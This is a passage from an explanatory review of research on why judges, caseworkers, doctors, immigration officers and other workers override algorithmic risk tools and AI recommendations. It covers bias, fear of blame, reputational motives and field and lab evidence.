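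Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation by observing and interviewing 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, such as earlier reports, criminal records or public medical care. Black families have more such history on average, so discounting it would lower their scores more often. One caseworker, for example, wanted to reject a report with the maximum score of 20. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, but the child was already in custody, so an investigation seemed pointless.

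GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by one of the researchers, reports that most of the workers saw the smaller racial gap as a side effect of considering each family's circumstances. Five caseworkers, however, said they considered race to allow for bias in who gets reported. One of them thought that white people were reported less and that many reports about Black families were "bogus".

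The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the period the data cover, and the researchers showed workers the figures before asking about them, so workers may have given a reason that sounded right in hindsight. The simplest alternative explanation is that they kept making decisions much as before. In the corrected data, they investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool was introduced, and almost exactly the same shares afterwards. The overrides may therefore be old habits that differed from the tool's new recommendations, as with some of Virginia's sentencing judges.

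*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another child-protection agency, found that giving workers access to a scoring tool reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Low scores may have corrected workers' assumptions about Black families, but these workers also cared about equality, and another office might respond differently. Kentucky's recommendations widened the racial gap, so a tool's effect on disparities seems to depend on who uses it and how.

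### Prejudice or private information

A judge may override lenient recommendations more often for one group because she has private information that happens to be more common in that group. For example, more of its members may have recently threatened a witness, which the score does not include. She may also treat membership of the group as evidence of risk, which economists call statistical discrimination. This can be accurate on average and still be unlawful. Or she may detain members of that group at a lower level of risk, which is how prejudice would appear in the simple threshold model. All three would raise the rate of harsh overrides for the group.

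Adding more facts from the court file to a comparison helps only partly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* points out that defendants may still differ in risk in ways the researcher cannot observe. Experiments avoid this problem by giving decision-makers fictitious people who are identical except for race. But they miss discrimination that works through seemingly neutral facts, such as when a rule counts old convictions heavily, and researchers cannot realistically use fictitious defendants in actual bail hearings.

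Another test compares rearrest rates among the defendants a judge only just released. If judges use one threshold for everyone and estimate risk correctly, these marginal defendants should be rearrested at the same rate whether they are Black or white, even if the average risk of the two groups differs. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* applied the test in Miami and Philadelphia, using differences in strictness between judges to identify marginal defendants. The white defendants in this group were 19.8 percentage points more likely than the Black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended. Judges had therefore released riskier white defendants than Black ones at the margin, which private information and accurate statistical discrimination cannot explain on their own.

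Rearrest is an imperfect measure of misconduct, but if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true difference would be larger. The test cannot separate hostility from honest mistakes, because a judge who sincerely overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants will also release only the safest of them. The study also did not look at overrides specifically. In Kentucky, the equivalent test would compare the Black and white defendants for whom judges only just accepted a lenient recommendation.

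One can also test directly for private information by checking whether people override a tool more often when it is wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County made this possible, because workers saw incorrect scores for some reports until late 2017. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that workers used their discretion to counteract those errors, which they could have done only if they had other information about the families. This makes it more likely that some of their overrides were based on real knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge, rather than habit, narrowed the racial gap. Accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%).

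Decision-makers may also favour a group because of a legitimate aim rather than a belief about risk. For example, Virginia judges who were lenient towards young defendants may have known that young people reoffend more but thought them less to blame. Their leniency would appear as bias in a test based on rearrest.

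## How fear of blame moves overrides

Fear of blame could explain why so many overrides in courts and probation offices are harsh. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, her decision may be in the newspapers. If she jails someone who would have behaved himself, nobody will ever know. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can see one kind of mistake, such as a bad release, but not the opposite kind, such as an unnecessary detention.
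2. When a visible mistake happens, a decision-maker who departed from a recommendation gets more of the blame than one who followed it.
3. Decision-makers care about blame.
4. Their overrides therefore lean towards the mistake that nobody can see.

Each premise has decent evidence, at least in some settings, but the conclusion is less certain. A recommendation to release helps protect the reputation of a judge who follows it, which should reduce harsh overrides. A judge who fears blame may also still release more people than a very strict tool would.

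### The arithmetic

Suppose the judge in the simple threshold model counts only the harm to herself. If a bad release does her 5 units of harm and a detention does her 1, she releases anyone with a risk below 1/5, or 20%.

A recommendation changes the penalty she expects for a bad release. If the tool recommended release, she can share the blame with whoever designed it, so the penalty might be only 3.5. If the tool recommended detention, she has ignored a warning, and the penalty might be 7.

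| Recommendation | Cost to her of a bad release | She releases below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20% |
| Release | 3.5 | 29% |
| Detention | 7 | 14% |

If the tool recommends release for everyone with a risk below 40%, the judge follows it up to 29% and detains the people between 29% and 40%, so all her overrides are harsh. If the tool's cut-off is 10% instead, she releases the people between 10% and 14% against its advice and follows it for everyone else, so all her overrides are lenient. She fears blame equally in both cases. That fear makes her harsher than she would otherwise be, but the direction of her overrides also depends on the tool's cut-off.

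Albright uses a similar model for money bail, which jails only the defendants who don't pay. The model assumes that if a defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime, nobody blames the judge, because she was visibly strict in demanding money. If half of defendants pay, her expected loss from setting money bail is 0.5 instead of 1, and her threshold falls from 20% to 10%, so she uses bail to protect herself even when the risk is lower. The assumption is a little too strong, since one of Albright's examples is a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime.

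### Which mistakes people can see

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that bail, lending and mental health care share this lopsidedness. In bail it exists almost by definition, because a jailed defendant cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

Unnecessary detentions are visible in aggregate, however. Kentucky reformed its bail law in 2011 because its incarcerated population had grown so much over the previous decade. Legislators could see the crowding and its cost, but nobody could trace them to one judge's decision about one defendant. The legislature and the judges therefore had different reasons to worry, which is one reason a legislature might want to recommend release.

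The less visible mistake isn't always the cautious one. With anticoagulants, a bleed in a treated patient is more visible than the harm from not treating, so fear of blame could lead doctors to undertreat. The argument also assumes that one mistake is less visible than the other, which isn't true for sales planners, whose mistakes are visible in both directions.

### Who gets the blame

Experiments with mock jurors can test whether departing from a recommendation attracts blame, because researchers can change the recommendation while keeping the harm the same. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave American adults one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. In each story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment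 harms her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States in 2023 and extended it to Germany. The table rearranges the American results so that each row covers a single treatment.

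| Study and treatment given | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues, standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Tobia and colleagues, nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose, doctors who had followed the AI scored 1.2 points higher than those who had gone against it in the first study, and 0.4 points higher in the second. Giving the standard dose added another 0.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. So following medical custom also protects doctors, and a doctor whose AI recommends an unusual treatment has to go against either the AI or custom. This would explain why doctors gained no protection by rejecting nonstandard advice.

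The penalty for rejecting the AI was only a third as large in the second study. People may have become less impressed by AI since 2020, but the two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the comparison is rough. Doctors also penalized colleagues for rejecting advice, which matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The 248 German doctors in the second study gave an average rating of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it.

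Both studies may overstate the penalty because harm always followed the doctor's decision. Participants who read that she had rejected the AI's advice could easily assume that following it would have saved the patient, a point experts would argue about at a real trial.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, he overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was about 6 percentage points lower, at 50%, when the radiologist had agreed with an AI that also missed the bleed. It was almost 20 points higher, at nearly 75%, when he had disagreed with an AI that found it.

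Participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI makes mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed a bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third after they learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

These verdicts make it risky for radiologists to dismiss an AI's warning, while ordering a follow-up for something the AI missed has little downside for them. If they respond to this, most of their overrides should lead to more testing. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. But the experiments measured only how jurors might react, so they don't show whether radiologists behave this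 way.

### Answering for the result or for the process

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of psychological experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) distinguish between having to answer for an outcome and having to answer for how one reached a decision. They conclude that people think more carefully and self-critically when they must justify their process, particularly to an audience whose views they don't know. A judge who expects blame only if a released defendant reoffends is answering for one kind of bad outcome rather than for the decision process.

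The Penn State page reports an experiment, published in March 2026, in which the way a radiologist read a scan affected how much people blamed him for overriding an AI. The 282 participants read that he had rejected the AI's correct warning and missed a brain bleed. In one version, he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he also read it beforehand, without the AI's answer. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

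The override and the harm were the same in both versions, so a doctor can get some protection from blame by showing that she took care, as well as by following the AI. This could make doctors less afraid of well-founded overrides, but it might also encourage hospitals to require a second reading even where it catches nothing.

Accountability can also make people less deferential to a machine. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from trusting the aid than students who did not, probably because they were accountable for all their mistakes, including those they made by following the aid.

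### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky (April 2025 version) is the best field evidence on reputational cover. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer calls a judge within 24 hours of booking, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a bail decision within a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used one fixed formula to score risk, and a score of 14 or more counted as high risk.

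House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011 and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The formula for calculating risk levels stayed the same, so a judge who already used those levels learned nothing new about a defendant's risk. If recommendations affect decisions only by conveying predictions, her decisions should not have changed.

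The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The recommendation applied to scores below 14, while one that matched judges' existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4.

Albright measured the effect in two ways, using about 131,000 cases. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom there was still no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low- and moderate-risk group, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half.

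The other method compares defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. They were about equally risky, but after June 2011 only those below the line had a recommendation for release. Those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of this gap had other causes, because the line also separates the label "moderate" from the label "high", and prior felony convictions are more common just above it. Both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one (a difference-in-discontinuities design) gives an effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% release rate just above the line.

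The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges hearing the label when they previously would not have. Albright estimates how often judges already used the label by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2024, gave the figure as 40%.

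As another check, Albright looked only at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a risk score of zero. Judges hardly need a label to see that these people are low risk. Release without money bail still rose by 14–15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

### Whether Kentucky's judges were avoiding blame

Since the predictions had not changed, Albright infers that the recommendation made a bad release less damaging to the judge. As she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Anecdotes support this, such as judges in New York saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

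But the judges' decisions could have changed for other reasons. The judges may have followed the recommendation out of duty, because they respected the legislature's view of how many people should await trial in jail. This would raise their threshold without any fear of blame. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason, which an override required. A reason as short as "flight risk" was enough, so this took little effort, but even a little effort could matter in a call of only a few minutes.

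The recommendation may also have given judges some information. "Moderate" means riskier than "low", but the label doesn't show how many moderate-risk defendants will miss court or commit a crime. When the state recommended release, judges could reasonably have concluded that these defendants were safer than they had thought. This explanation is less convincing for people with a misdemeanour charge and no record.

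The law ran to about 150 pages, and its other provisions could also have affected the results. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of defendants reaching judges, so Albright excluded those offences. Albright also had less than three months of data with the same risk formula from before the law, which makes it hard to rule out trends that had already begun.

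Albright shows convincingly that the recommendation itself had an effect, but less convincingly that blame was the reason. A direct test would compare judges who had more to fear from blame with those who had less. If the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame, it should have had a larger effect on judges close to an election, or in cases that could make headlines. If judges followed it out of duty or convenience, those differences should be small.

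Whatever the mechanism, its effect was limited. The rate at which judges followed the recommendation in low- and moderate-risk cases rose 15 percentage points from 31%, so they still overrode it in more than half of those cases.

### Before an election

Elections can change how much a judge fears blame while the tool stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Their sample has 38,953 cases heard by 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Of those judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017, and the other 38 serve as a comparison group, which the counts of Alabama's overrides by election year lack.

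Just before the election, judges on the ballot were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. They made fewer lenient overrides when a bad release could have lost them their jobs, which is good evidence that judges care about blame. This pattern also fits the finding that some judges become stricter after a shocking case involving another judge's defendant.

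It is weaker evidence that the recommendation itself mattered. An anxious judge who had never seen the tool might also start by detaining the riskiest defendants, who are the ones the tool recommends detaining. Comparing defendants just above and just below the tool's cut-off would help separate the two explanations. If judges were afraid of having ignored a warning, the gap in release rates at the cut-off should widen before an election and narrow after it.

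The extra detentions made little difference to pretrial misconduct. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this sort of public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. That may be right, but with 17 judges and one election, the effect would be hard to detect even if judges were detaining the right people. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases. Suppose judges detained an extra tenth of those defendants, or 2% of everyone. If 40% of those extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.8 percentage points.

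The same data don't fit easily with the claim that fear of blame makes overrides mostly harsh. Angelova and colleagues report in their appendix that judges released 67% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and 88% of those whom it recommended releasing. That is about 134 lenient overrides and 96 harsh ones per 1,000 cases. These judges faced elections and reacted to them, yet most of their overrides were lenient. This can happen because fear of blame lowers a judge's threshold for detaining defendants, but her overrides will be mostly harsh only if her threshold falls below the tool's.

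### Immigration officers

American immigration officers behave much more as the blame argument predicts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people facing deportation, uses a risk tool to help decide whom to hold. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have done the same.

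On 5 June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more willing to override a detention recommendation, although the tool was now recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

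ICE officers may have become less lenient because they lost protection from blame. Before ICE removed the tool's recommendation to release, an officer who released someone could sometimes cite it, but afterwards she never could. Kentucky fits this explanation, since lenience rose there after the state added a recommendation to release.

But ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day, and the tool began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman cannot say how much of the fall in releases came from the new scores and how much from the missing recommendation. Albright's study is better evidence about recommendations because Kentucky's risk formula stayed the same, even though the change at ICE was proportionally larger.

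Officers may also have been following orders. Unlike judges, they answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions, and Hausman suggests that this might explain why they so rarely overrode the tool in favour of release. ICE had decided to detain more people and used the software to carry out that decision. Even an officer who did not fear the public's reaction to a bad release could have gone along with it, because she agreed with the policy or because she saw no point in ordering a release that her supervisor would cancel.

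### Withholding recommendations

If people follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, they will sometimes do so when they know better. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this problem and suggest a remedy. In their model, the judge and the tool's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. Detaining a harmless person costs $c_I$ and releasing a dangerous one costs $c_{II}$. But the judge also suffers a personal penalty if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty is $\Delta_I$ for a needless detention and $\Delta_{II}$ for a bad release. She releases a defendant when his risk is no higher than

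$$\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}} \ \text{(no recommendation)}, \qquad \frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}} \ \text{(detention)}, \qquad \frac{c_I+\Delta_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I} \ \text{(release)}.$$

With costs of 1 and 5, the first threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, which is lower than the 20% in the earlier arithmetic because this model assigns a cost to detention only if the defendant would have behaved. If $\Delta_{II}$ is 2, a detention recommendation lowers the threshold to 1/8, or 12.5%.

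McLaughlin and Spiess expect $\Delta_I$ to be the smaller penalty, since few people will complain about an unnecessary detention or a pointless medical test. If it were zero, a recommendation to release would not change the judge's threshold, and Kentucky's law should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk levels. So either Kentucky's judges faced some penalty for rejecting a lenient recommendation, even if it was only having to give a reason, or following the recommendation reduced the blame for a bad release, which Albright's model includes but McLaughlin and Spiess's does not.

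McLaughlin and Spiess show that the penalty in the model can also arise without blame, from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If a judge treats the recommendation as her starting point, a mistake from departing from it will feel worse than one from following it, even if nobody else finds out. A judge who follows a tool too closely may therefore just want to avoid regret.

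Either way, she doesn't use her private information. She may have good reason to think that a defendant is safe and still detain him because the tool recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can even lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. One remedy is for the tool to be more sparing with the recommendation that judges follow too often. For example, if judges are too reluctant to release people against its advice, it should recommend detention in fewer cases than it would if it made the decision itself.

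Their other remedy is for the tool to withhold its advice when it is least certain. One of their examples shows why this could help. The tool and the judge each have a number between 0 and 1 that summarises their information about a defendant, and his risk is the average of the two. Wrongly releasing him and wrongly detaining him are equally bad, so the judge should release him if the average is no more than 0.5. If the tool's number is 0.6 and the judge's is 0.2, the average is 0.4 and she should release him.

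But the judge treats any score above 0.5 as a recommendation to detain. She may face a penalty if she goes against that recommendation and the release turns out badly. If that penalty is as bad for her as the mistake itself, she will release him only if the average is at most one-third, so she detains him. If the tool withholds its number, she assumes it is about 0.5. The average is then 0.35, and she releases him because there is no recommendation to go against.

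Withholding scores helps only when the scores are borderline. Suppose the judge's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.6, she makes the worse choice in a third of cases when she sees it and in a tenth when she doesn't. If the score is 0.4, she makes no mistakes when she sees it and makes them in a tenth of cases when she doesn't. Withholding both scores still improves her choices overall. But if the score is 0.9, withholding it raises the share of worse choices from a tenth to four-tenths, because she loses a clear warning.

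This result comes from a model that assumes the judge and the designer want the same thing apart from the penalty. Kentucky's legislators plainly thought that judges were setting money bail too often, so to them, a judge who followed the recommendation against her own inclination was a success. Their law also withheld advice in a way, since it recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so no judge there had to defy a recommendation to detain.

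Judges might also not treat a missing recommendation as neutral. If the tool withholds advice only in borderline cases, everyone will learn that no recommendation means a borderline case. When a released defendant commits a serious crime, a journalist could still ask why the judge freed someone the tool had not recommended for release.

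## Overriding to look competent

Fear of blame often gives people a reason to follow a recommendation. But a loan officer who approves exactly the applicants the software would approve gives her employer no sign that she knows anything the software doesn't. If she worries about looking replaceable, she has a reason to override the software now and then, even when she suspects it is right.

A reviewer can show independence by refusing an applicant the software would approve or by approving one it would refuse. The wish to look competent therefore predicts too many overrides of both recommendations, without favouring caution. If the software approves most applicants, most overrides will still be refusals because there are more approvals to override, so evidence of this motive would be a high override rate for each recommendation.

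### The worker and the manager

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models this motive as a game between a worker and his manager. Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean people's reluctance to use an algorithm's forecasts even when they are better than their own. Weitzner shows that a fully rational worker could behave this way, whereas most explanations treat the behavior as a bias.

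The worker forecasts something with two equally likely outcomes, such as whether the firm's cash flow will rise or fall. He forms his own view and also sees the algorithm's forecast. The algorithm is right more often than a low-skill worker's view but less often than a high-skill worker's. The worker knows his own type, while the manager initially thinks both types are equally likely. She sees the algorithm's forecast, his forecast and eventually the outcome, but never his private view. He cares only about how skilled she thinks he is, because his future pay depends on it.

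Without the algorithm, the worker would report his own view, since the manager could judge him only by his accuracy. With it, the firm would do best if high-skill workers reported their own views and low-skill workers copied the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. If only high-skill workers ever overrode the algorithm, an override would convince the manager that the worker was high-skill, even if his forecast was wrong. Low-skill workers would then want to override too.

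As more low-skill workers override the algorithm, an override impresses the person judging them less. Eventually a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm does equally well by overriding or giving way, because an override earns him more credit than a matching forecast with the same result but is also more likely to be wrong. He therefore overrides in some disagreements and gives way in the rest, while high-skill workers always report their own views.

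### A numerical case

Suppose low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 80% and high-skill workers 90%. Under the efficient arrangement, forecasts would be right 85% of the time. Under Weitzner's equations, a low-skill worker instead overrides the algorithm in about 46% of the cases where the two disagree. The next table gives the manager's resulting estimate of the chance that a worker is high-skill.

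| Worker's forecast | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the algorithm | 78% | 33% |
| Matched the algorithm | 53% | 12% |

When a low-skill worker and the algorithm disagree, the algorithm is right about 77% of the time. If he overrides it, he therefore usually gets the 33% and occasionally the 78%. If he follows it, he usually gets the 53% and occasionally the 12%. Both choices average about 43%, so he is willing to make either one.

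Now take 1,000 forecasts, half from each type of worker.

| | Low-skill | High-skill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the algorithm | 235 | 130 | 365 |
| Overrides | 107 | 130 | 237 |
| Overrides where the worker was right | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| Overrides where the algorithm was right | 82 | 40 | 122 |

On average, the overrides do slightly more harm than good, so the workers are right 79.3% of the time, a little less often than the algorithm. The results differ widely between the types of worker, and high-skill workers' overrides are right more than twice as often as they are wrong.

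In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers are 55% accurate, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers defer to the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, and overall accuracy is 58.5%, against 60% for the algorithm alone. In this model, workers can do worse than the algorithm only if the algorithm is more accurate than the average worker's unaided judgment. If the average worker is more accurate than the algorithm, needless overrides waste some of the algorithm's value, but the final forecasts are still more accurate than the algorithm's.

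Needless overrides are more common when the algorithm is less accurate. If its accuracy in the first example fell from 80% to 70%, low-skill workers would override it in about 65% of disagreements instead of 46%, although they should still always follow it.

Weitzner notes that the model fits the finding that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. Simple overconfidence could also explain this finding, so it is weak support for the reputational explanation. The model works only if some workers are better than the algorithm, because otherwise an override could not be a sign of skill. It applies better to a treasurer who makes a few important forecasts than to a planner who makes hundreds, because a manager who sees hundreds of results can soon judge skill from those alone.

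Hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager would remove the incentive, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and the firm would lose a way to tell who is skilled. A guaranteed wage would also work in the model, but Weitzner doubts that firms would offer one, partly because it could attract mainly low-skill workers.

### Judges who contradict earlier decisions

Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, had reached a similar conclusion about courts, where earlier decisions take the place of the algorithm. In the model, a judge hears a case in which earlier, non-binding decisions point one way. Her own reading of the law is between 50% and 100% reliable, depending on her ability, which only she knows. The losing side may appeal, and the model assumes for simplicity that the appeals court is always right. The people who decide on promotions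 see whether she contradicted the earlier decisions and whether the appeals court reversed her.

Contradicting earlier decisions makes a judge look able, because able judges need those decisions less. Being wrong makes her look less able, but the promotion committee finds out only if someone appeals.

Suppose the earlier decisions are right 80% of the time. If appeals were free, a judge who cared only about the correct outcome would contradict them when her own reading differed and was more than about 74% reliable. This cut-off is below 80% because the appeals court can correct her. Levy's equations put the careerist judge's cut-off at about 57%, so careerist judges whose readings are between 57% and 74% reliable contradict earlier decisions that they ought to follow. Those below 57% follow the earlier decisions to avoid being appealed, since losers appeal about half of the decisions that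 contradict earlier ones and only 9% of those that follow them.

In Levy's model, middling judges contradict too often and the weakest play it safe, whereas in Weitzner's, low-skill workers do all the needless overriding. But Weitzner points out that if low-skill workers varied in accuracy, the more accurate ones would do the overriding, so the two models differ less than they seem to.

Levy also finds that judges behave more efficiently when their promotion depends on outsiders than when it depends on senior judges. Senior judges can work out the right answer themselves, but outsiders learn it only from appeals. Contradicting earlier decisions is therefore riskier when outsiders decide on promotion, because it attracts the appeals that expose mistakes. Reviewing overrides more closely than other decisions might have a similar effect. Federal probation offices do this when they require a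 supervisor to approve every override.

### What patients and colleagues think

Both models predict that relying on outside guidance will make a person look less able. Weitzner cites consistent evidence from Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

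Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, found what looks like the opposite when they asked 730 British adults to imagine an appointment at which a computerised aid recommended a test to rule out serious disease. Participants were more satisfied with a doctor who followed the advice, and more likely to recommend her.

These findings may be compatible, since patients could prefer a doctor who needs no computer and still dislike one who consults it and then ignores it. In that case, a doctor who wants to impress her patients should avoid the aid, because overriding it would lower their opinion of her. Participants in the British study may also have been rewarding caution, because following the advice always meant doing the test. A study in which the aid sometimes advised against a test would show whether they were.

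### Workers under observation

In a more direct test of the motive, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and, if it differed, kept their answer or switched. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist then scored the workers, and high scorers had a better chance of a second job at double the pay.

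For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist's instructions were to judge only how accurate the worker would be at the same task with the same AI.

Workers overrode the AI in 44% of disagreements when their switches to its answer were visible, compared with 36% when they were private, and their accuracy was lower (76.4% versus 79.1%). The extra overrides were no better than random ones. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's data, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the observed workers.

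No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, so these overrides weren't evidence of the superior skill in Weitzner's model. But the workers were right to expect a penalty for following the AI. Almog later asked some of them to rate one another. Part of their pay depended on a partner's accuracy, and they were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly. They marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, although following this AI more often would generally have made a partner more accurate.

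Almog also let workers choose one compliment for their public feedback. Only 12% chose "confidence in your own judgment" over effort or skill, but 26% did when they expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. The second group's instructions mentioned that heavy reliance might concern employers, which may have increased their worry, but did not suggest emphasising confidence. Confidence also separates high-skill from low-skill workers in Weitzner's model, where the better-informed worker can more safely disagree.

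People care how they look even when no job depends on it. In Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people did the same task for a bonus based only on accuracy, then joined a short video call to hear whether they had won it. Half of them expected the caller to also compare their use of the AI with the average. That half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The caller was a stranger with no influence over their pay, so embarrassment alone may cause some of these overrides.

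### Tennis umpires

Since 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments have been able to challenge an official's line call. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that reconstructs where the ball landed, then shows its answer on a screen in the stadium, and that answer overrules the official's call if the two differ. These challenges show what people do when a machine can reveal their mistakes to a crowd, although they are not human overrides, because officials make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's output.

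*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls at tournaments with and without challenges. With challenges, officials called more close balls "in". Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and fell by 4.1 points for balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside it. Accuracy within 100 millimetres of the line improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

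A wrong "out" call is more troublesome to correct than a wrong "in" call. The "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire must decide whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or replay it. Players can argue about that decision, whereas correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally settles who won the point.

Officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, even though challenges corrected about 34% of those and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. If they had only wanted to avoid public correction, they would probably have shifted the other way. The shift looks more like an attempt to avoid disputes than to protect a reputation for accuracy. Almog and colleagues caution that embarrassment, learning from the replays and pressure from supervisors could all have contributed. The shift is also less certain when they compare only tournaments observed under both systems.

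### When the two motives conflict

Fear of blame and the wish to look skilled can both lead a judge to detain someone whom a tool recommends releasing. Detention protects her from blame if the defendant is dangerous, and it shows that she uses her own judgment. The motives conflict when the tool recommends detention, because following it is safer for her but releasing the defendant shows more independence. Kentucky's tool recommended only lenience, so we can't use override rates there to tell the two motives apart.

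Records that include cautious recommendations are more useful. Immigration officers almost never overrode recommendations to detain, and only about 1% of federal probation officers' overrides lowered a risk level. If these officers were trying to look skilled, they did it almost always by being stricter than the tool. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of detention recommendations, which fits the wish to look skilled better, but judges who ignored the tool would also have rejected many of them. The manufacturers' sales planners may fit it best. They changed most of the software's forecasts and made almost as many cuts as increases, as people might do to show that software can't replace them, though many may simply have thought they knew better.

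The most informative experiment would show the recommendation to the decision-maker but hide it from whoever evaluates her. A judge who fears blame releases riskier people when the tool recommends release than when it recommends detention, because the recommendation affects how much she would be blamed for a mistake. If nobody else could see it, she would use the same risk threshold for everyone, and so would override more recommendations of both kinds. A judge who overrides to look skilled would override less, because nobody would know she had disagreed with the tool.

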